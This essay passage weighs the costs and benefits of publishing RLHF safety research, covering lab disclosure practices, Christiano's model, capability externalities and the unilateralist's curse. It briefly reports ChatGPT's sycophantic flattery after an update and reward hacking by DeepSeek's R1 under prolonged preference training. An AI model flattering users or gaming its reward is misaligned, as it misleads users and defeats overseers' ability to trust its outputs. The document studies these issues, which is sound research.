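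OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after Anthropic's statement. Its technical report gave no details of the model's size, data, computing or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to share more with some outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI's charter had predicted that it would publish less, but not that competition would be the main reason.

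The report still included some findings about RLHF. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, so RLHF had hardly changed what the model knew. Post-training also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Both results help people understand RLHF without revealing how to build GPT-4. OpenAI also published details about its training in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

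### Open models and open recipes

In July 2023, Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 chat models and described how it had trained them. It used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model struggled to learn both. Labellers supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model as the reward models improved. In the early rounds, it generated several answers to each prompt and trained on the best, and it added PPO only at the end. Meta hoped the release would let others reproduce such models and make them safer, but it did not release either reward model or the more than one million comparisons it had collected.

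The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published the most complete training recipes. It released the weights, code and training data for Tülu 3 in November 2024 and for Olmo 3 a year later. Olmo 3's pretraining data is public as well, so outsiders can follow the model from the first stage of training to the last. These releases best suit a safety researcher who wants to know at which stage a behaviour such as sycophancy begins.

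Human raters play little part in the recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o made most of the judgements for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, the researchers made many of the comparisons without a judge, by treating a large model's answer as better than a tiny model's. Both methods are cheap and easy to share, but outsiders can't learn from either what happens when a laboratory trains a model on the judgements of tired, biased or expert people.

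Chinese companies have also released weights and detailed papers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model and a paper describing its method, but not the training data. In September, the journal *Nature* published a longer version of the paper, which explained how R1 learned to handle questions whose answers no program can check. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. In the final stage of training, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The finding matches what Gao and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

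In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. The figure for InstructGPT was 1.8%. American companies rarely publish such numbers for their leading models, so much of what outsiders know about reinforcement learning at this scale comes from China.

### Google DeepMind publishes less

By contrast, Google DeepMind has tightened its vetting of papers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Its report, recounted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), drew on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth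 publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers today. Google described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

The reported motive was commercial, as investors had worried that Google was losing its lead to companies such as OpenAI. Other researchers can still check the work after a six-month delay, but some results may already be known by then, since the delay is longer than the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

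Other restrictions are harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers could warn users and would not teach a competitor to build a stronger model. These claims come from unnamed staff, but they fit what one would expect when a company judges what is too sensitive to publish by its commercial interests.

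Google DeepMind still publishes on RLHF. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves out details needed to repeat their work, but competitors can still learn from it that large savings are possible and roughly where to look for them.

### China's draft export controls

Governments may soon affect these decisions too. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

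The exemption covers published methods, which nobody can recall, so R1's recipe would stay freely available whatever the final list contains. New work is less certain. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, but a company would still need a licence for anything on the list. If the rules take effect in this form, Chinese laboratories could become slower to publish new training methods, and outsiders would lose one of their best sources on reinforcement learning at large scale.

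### How much of RLHF is public?

The releases differ most in whether they include the comparisons.

| Release | Method explained? | Comparisons released? | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes, by people | Small models only |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Yes | Yes, by people | No |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | No | No |
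| Llama 2, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Yes, with code | Yes, mostly by AI | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Yes, with code | Yes, mostly without people | Yes |

The basic RLHF technique is effectively public. Anyone can look up how to train a reward model, how to set the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and which implementation details matter. Free software runs PPO and DPO on open models. Even if every safety researcher stopped publishing on RLHF, a new company could still build a competent chatbot from what is already available.

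Good human data is much scarcer. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons and Anthropic's total about 235,000, less than a quarter of what Meta collected for Llama 2. Both sets are old and record ordinary contractors' opinions of models far weaker than today's. The leading companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers for judgements and collect ratings from hundreds of millions of users, but they keep nearly all of this data private. They have commercial reasons to do so, and they also have to protect the privacy of users' conversations.

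Outsiders know even less about how RLHF behaves in the largest models. They can't see how companies combine human judgements with AI judgements and automatic checks, or how long a frontier model can train against a reward model before its answers get worse. The leading laboratories have the models, experts and money to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with real human judges. They may already know whether a few thousand expert judgements are enough to train a capable model well, but none has published the answer.

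## How can a researcher decide about one result?

Anthropic sends difficult publication decisions to a formal review, and Conjecture requires everyone on a secret project to agree before releasing anything. The people deciding still have to estimate how much good or harm a result would do. Paul Christiano made such an estimate for safety research as a whole.

### Christiano's model of the whole field

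Conjecture's February 2023 post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argued that safety researchers should need overwhelming evidence before they advance capabilities. Christiano commented that a useful version of the post would have to use numbers, and he offered a model with three:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
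- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

C is larger than one because faster AI development leaves less time for all the work that prepares the world for AI, and safety research is only part of that work. A value of 10 means that safety research accounts for about a tenth of the useful work.

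Suppose A is 10%. In a month, safety researchers make one month of safety progress. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have added a tenth of a month of capability progress (B). Their safety work adds 10% of that (A) as a side effect, or about seven hours. Each hour does as much harm as losing ten hours of safety research (C), so seven hours do as much harm as losing three days. The harm is therefore A × B × C, or 10% of the benefit. If A is 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

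Christiano's own estimate was about 1%. In the model, only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer, but he thought it accounted for less than 30% of that progress, with the rest coming from sources such as more computing power and experience with products. He also thought that being cautious by avoiding risky topics would do a lot of damage. Because research on any one topic has diminishing returns, he guessed that abandoning 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as damaging as cutting back evenly on all of them.

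Other guesses give very different results.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's low guess | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Christiano's high guess | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Side effects as large as direct work | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Side effects ten times as large | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| Safety research is 1% of useful preparation | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

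Christiano considered B the most important disagreement. He thought many people in the safety community would put it at about 100%, and at about 1,000% for the alignment work they considered good. B can exceed 100% only if safety researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they could by trying. That could happen if they have ideas that other researchers miss. In another discussion, a commenter gave Christiano's work on human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter much less to progress than spending money on larger models.

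C has probably risen since 2023. Christiano expected it to increase as the world began to respond to AI, and governments and companies now do much more work that would benefit from extra time. If C is 30, his high guess becomes 30%, which is still well below the benefit.

### The case for avoiding side effects altogether

Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, has argued for a stricter rule. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests that safety researchers try to avoid capability externalities, which are increases in general capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. Hendrycks also defended the rule in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts he co-wrote that year.

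Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy on a standard test. Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was built for. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can appear to advance safety just by building a more accurate classifier. But if the trend they found held, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% at detecting anomalies, where guessing scores 50%. Further progress requires methods that improve detection without relying on accuracy.

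They list learning from users' preferences as a safety goal that predictably also makes models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather researchers taught models about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, than about which summary or piece of code people like best.

Christiano thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. The main reply, apparently by Hendrycks (it reuses passages from the series), accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what matters in the end. But it argued that researchers should aim for minimal side effects, which is harder to abuse than aiming directly for a good balance, because they face strong incentives to make models more capable and will find reasons to think their own work is worth the risk. The reply gave InstructGPT as an example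 of alignment work that had greatly sped up AI by making ChatGPT arrive sooner.

Researchers have reasons to judge their own work kindly. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes answers to a checklist about its own effects on safety and capabilities, and concludes that it "promotes safety more than hindering it". That may well be true, but researchers who reached the opposite conclusion about their own paper would probably not have published it.

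Christiano's answer was that the rule can favour the worse project. He compared one that produces a unit of safety progress and no capability progress with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where a unit is whatever takes a given amount of labour. He would score each project as

safety progress − X · capability progress

where X is the harm from a unit of capability progress. His three-number model implies that X is A × C, or between 0.1 and 1. The mixed project then scores at least 9 and the pure one scores 1, although the rule of minimal side effects favours the pure one. If the researchers have overestimated their safety progress tenfold, however, the mixed project scores less than 1 and the rule gives the right answer. The dispute is therefore largely about how badly researchers misjudge their own work.

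The proposed measurements could also miss RLHF's effect on capabilities. RLHF alone lowered InstructGPT's scores on all four of the standard benchmarks discussed earlier, and it hardly changed GPT-4's exam results. A researcher who measured only benchmark accuracy would have concluded that RLHF had no capability externality, yet the reply to Christiano treats it as one of the most harmful cases. The measurements would have to include how well a model follows instructions, which Pragmatic AI Safety counts as a general capability. RLHF and nearly every method that makes it more efficient would then fail the test, while research on RLHF's failures would usually pass.

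### Why an average doesn't settle one paper

Christiano's figure of 1% to 10% is an average over all safety research. Suppose that 99 papers out of 100 do nothing for capabilities and the other brings powerful AI 30 days closer. The average is then about seven hours per paper, but no paper has that effect. A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know whether their paper is the one that brings powerful AI closer.

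Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan made a similar point in 2023 about publishing interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks work inside. They expected a few publication decisions to account for most of the good and harm. So a researcher who has published five minor papers without bad consequences has learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tries to adapt Christiano's model to a single publication. It replaces A with the ratio of researchers who would use the result for safety to those who would use it for capabilities, and applies B and C to that publication alone. According to the post, it is essentially impossible to find hard numbers for any of these. Christiano's model also describes what happens when people choose projects without worrying about side effects, so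 it doesn't separate the effect of doing the work from the effect of publishing it.

### A comparison for one paper

None of these writers proposed the comparison below, though it borrows Christiano's C. Suppose that a published result would speed up safety research by S months and capabilities by K months, leaving out anything that others would soon have found themselves. If the team keeps the result private, a share s of the safety progress and a share k of the capability progress still occur, because the team and its employer can use the result. Publishing is better than privacy when

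(1 − s) · S > C · (1 − k) · K

The left side is the safety progress that secrecy would lose, and the right side is the harm that secrecy would prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 1, s is 0.3, k is 0.6 and C is 10. Secrecy then loses 0.7 months of safety progress. If K is 0.05, or a day and a half, secrecy prevents harm equal to 0.2 months of safety progress, so publishing is better. At a K of 0.3, or nine days, it prevents harm equal to 1.2 months, so secrecy is better. Publishing and secrecy are equally good when K is 0.175, a little over five days.

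Few papers speed up a whole field by a month, but only the ratio of K to S affects the choice. With the same s, k and C, privacy is the better option for a paper that speeds up safety research by one day if it speeds up capabilities by more than about four hours.

A method that needs a tenth as many human comparisons is a hard case. Suppose it speeds up safety research by 0.1 months, because safety teams can afford to use experts. Suppose it also speeds up capabilities by 0.02 months, or about 14 hours, because companies can train products that they couldn't afford before. Keeping the method secret would lose 0.07 months of safety progress and prevent harm equal to 0.08 months. The calculation can't settle a difference this small, because halving the guess for K would favour publishing, and nobody can estimate K to within a factor of two.

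The decision is easier for a newly discovered failure of RLHF. A team might find that reward models give high scores to confident but false statements about medicines, and that larger reward models do this more. If the finding helps safety as much as the labelling method but speeds up capabilities by only 0.002 months (about an hour and a half), secrecy loses 0.07 months of safety progress and prevents harm equal to 0.008. Publishing would still be better if K were eight times larger, or if C were 30. The exception is a failure that lets people get around a model's safeguards. K doesn't include that harm, and the team should tell developers before it tells everyone else.

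### When is privacy the best choice?

The comparison so far assumes that the team already has the result. A team that is still choosing a project can also decide not to do the work, and that choice has a value of zero. Publishing has a value of S − C·K, and keeping the result private has a value of s·S − C·k·K. The table shows both values in months of safety progress, again with s = 0.3 and k = 0.6.

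| Result | S | K | Value if published | Value if private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small side effect | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large side effect | 1 | 0.3 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Cheaper labelling | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| New failure of RLHF | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.018 |

In the second and third rows, keeping the result private is better than publishing it only because it does less harm, and the team would have done better to work on something else.

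This follows because k is larger than s, which means privacy reduces the benefit by a larger proportion than the harm. A result that would do good overall if published does less good in private, and one that would do harm overall still does harm. Privacy can be the best of the three options only if it preserves a larger share of the safety benefit than of the capability gain. It probably doesn't do that at a company whose product teams adopt every useful method.

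Hobbhahn and Chan consulted two researchers who had reached a similar view without a formula. Stephen Casper, who later led the survey of RLHF's problems, thought researchers should often avoid projects whose results they would not dare to publish. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought someone whose research is harmful to publish should probably have chosen a project that more clearly helps alignment. Shlegeris's advice also starts from the choice of project.

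### Rules of thumb from interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan offered rough criteria instead of a calculation. They considered foundational insights the riskiest to publish, because these can lead to major changes in how people design or train models. They thought methods that only detect something inside a model were less risky, and that further evidence for a known finding carried very little risk. They recommended showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely.

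These criteria carry over to RLHF fairly well. A new training algorithm is like a foundational insight, a test for sycophancy is like a detection method, and another demonstration that raters prefer long answers adds to a known finding. But interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities when Hobbhahn and Chan wrote. They knew of two papers on more capable designs that cited interpretability research as a core motivation. RLHF, however, was already used in commercial products, so a modest improvement could reach users within months. An RLHF paper therefore deserves more caution than an interpretability paper that seems equally foundational.

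Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. For RLHF, a researcher could ask whether a product team could use the result without learning anything about how RLHF fails. The cheaper labelling method would raise concern under this test, but the failure involving medicines would not.

### Between publication and silence

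A team can also release only part of a result, delay its release, or share it with fewer people. Each choice changes how much benefit and harm follows.

Delaying publication is the simplest option, but it holds back safety researchers for as long as it holds back companies. It makes most sense when someone can use the time, for example when developers need three months to fix a failure before attackers learn of it. Delaying a cheaper labelling method does less good, since companies will be looking for one in the meantime.

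A researcher can publish a finding without the method behind it, so that others learn what is possible or what goes wrong. This works well for failures. A team could publish examples of reward models favouring false medical claims, along with a test for the problem, and leave out an efficient training method it developed along the way. Withholding the method works less well for efficiency gains, because news of a tenfold saving encourages competitors to look for the method, while a safety group with little money still can't use it.

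A researcher could preserve much of the safety benefit of publishing a result by sharing it within a trusted group. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share interpretability research freely with each other and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but expected it to produce some before it could make AI safe. He acknowledged that secrecy harms research, and said that people who want AI insights kept private should worry about open capabilities research long before they worry about interpretability.

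Suppose such a network preserved 70% of the cheaper labelling method's safety benefit and allowed only 20% of its capability gain. The method would then produce a net gain of 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 months of safety progress, whereas publishing it or keeping it inside a company does harm. This is the strongest case for privacy, but it depends on members keeping their promise, and many of the people best able to use the method work for companies that sell AI.

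Nobody in that discussion seems to have worked out the practical details of sharing research privately. When asked how sharing would work beyond a single organisation, one supporter of secrecy suggested a website where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal agreements, but couldn't picture it working. Another commenter objected that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The objection also applies to software for training reward models and testing them for failures, but much less to a single measurement that a small group can check.

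Publishing without promotion is easier to arrange. Hobbhahn and Chan ranked forms of release by effort and likely readership, from a private document to a forum post, an online preprint and finally a conference paper. They warned that the order isn't reliable because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a paper. A team with an RLHF result could post the paper and skip the press release and investor presentation. Safety researchers who follow the subject would still find it. If half of the labelling method's effect on capabilities came from people who would learn of it only through the publicity, K would fall to 0.01, and quiet publication would be better than keeping the method private.

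### Should newcomers worry?

Careful methods of deciding can also do harm. In the discussion under *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, Nanda said people new to alignment research "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He thought this made them anxious and more likely to leave the field. Their early ideas are usually wrong anyway, and they improve by sharing those ideas and learning why.

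The post's author replied that a mistaken decision to publish can be irreversible, and that a newcomer could run through the model in a few minutes and, if necessary, consult someone more experienced. Nanda answered that the model seemed to involve ridiculously hard questions, which he struggled to answer even about his own research. He said asking for approval also has a drawback, because he would publish fewer blog posts if he had to show each one to a senior colleague. Another reply pointed out that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so what matters is how much harm it is likely to do.

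The author later added a note agreeing with Nanda. He had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous research might be, and he thought that trying never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had slowed his progress. A commenter agreed too, despite being quite worried that alignment research had sped up AI, because he expected the damage to come from experienced people who had made progress on the main problems of building AGI.

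Publishing seems right for most first projects on RLHF. For example, a student who finds that a small open model becomes more sycophantic after training should publish. But if a student's method repeatedly needs 90% fewer labels in careful experiments, that is unusual evidence that the result matters, and a second opinion from an experienced researcher is worth an hour.

### When several teams have the same result

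A second opinion also helps when several teams independently make the same discovery. If any of them can publish it, the most optimistic team decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such groups will act too often even if everyone wants what is best for the world.

In their model, each of N teams estimates the value of publishing, and each estimate contains an independent random error. If the true value is V, which is negative when publishing does harm, the probability that at least one team wrongly decides to publish is

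P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the probability that a team's error is too small to make publishing look good. Suppose that V is −1 and that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single team publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With five teams, the probability that at least one does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

The joint decision is also biased, this time against publishing, when everyone has to agree. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto most resolutions. Conjecture similarly requires everyone on a secret project to approve its release. If publishing a finding about reward models would have a value of +1 and five people judge it with the same errors as before, all five will approve only 42% of the time.

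Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in these situations become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision with the others, if they know who the others are and can do so without spreading the result. They can also correct for the problem on their own by imagining that everyone else has decided against publishing and asking whether they would still publish. In one version of the model, a team that knows it is alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. Each of two teams should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1. These figures assume that the true values of possible results vary around zero as much as the errors in the estimates do, and that every team follows the same strategy.

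In RLHF research, it is hard to know why other teams haven't published a result. A company may keep a method private only to stay ahead of its competitors, which is no evidence that publishing it would harm the world. A safety group that develops a cheaper labelling method and sees that no company has published one could therefore be wrong to conclude that others thought it too dangerous.

If companies already use the method, publishing it also adds less to capabilities. Suppose K was 0.3, as in the earlier example, but companies have already obtained three quarters of the capability gain. K then falls to 0.075, so secrecy prevents harm equal to only 0.3 months of safety progress, and publishing becomes the better choice. A safety group can sometimes check whether companies have such a method by asking people at several of them if they already have a way to save labels, without explaining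 its own.
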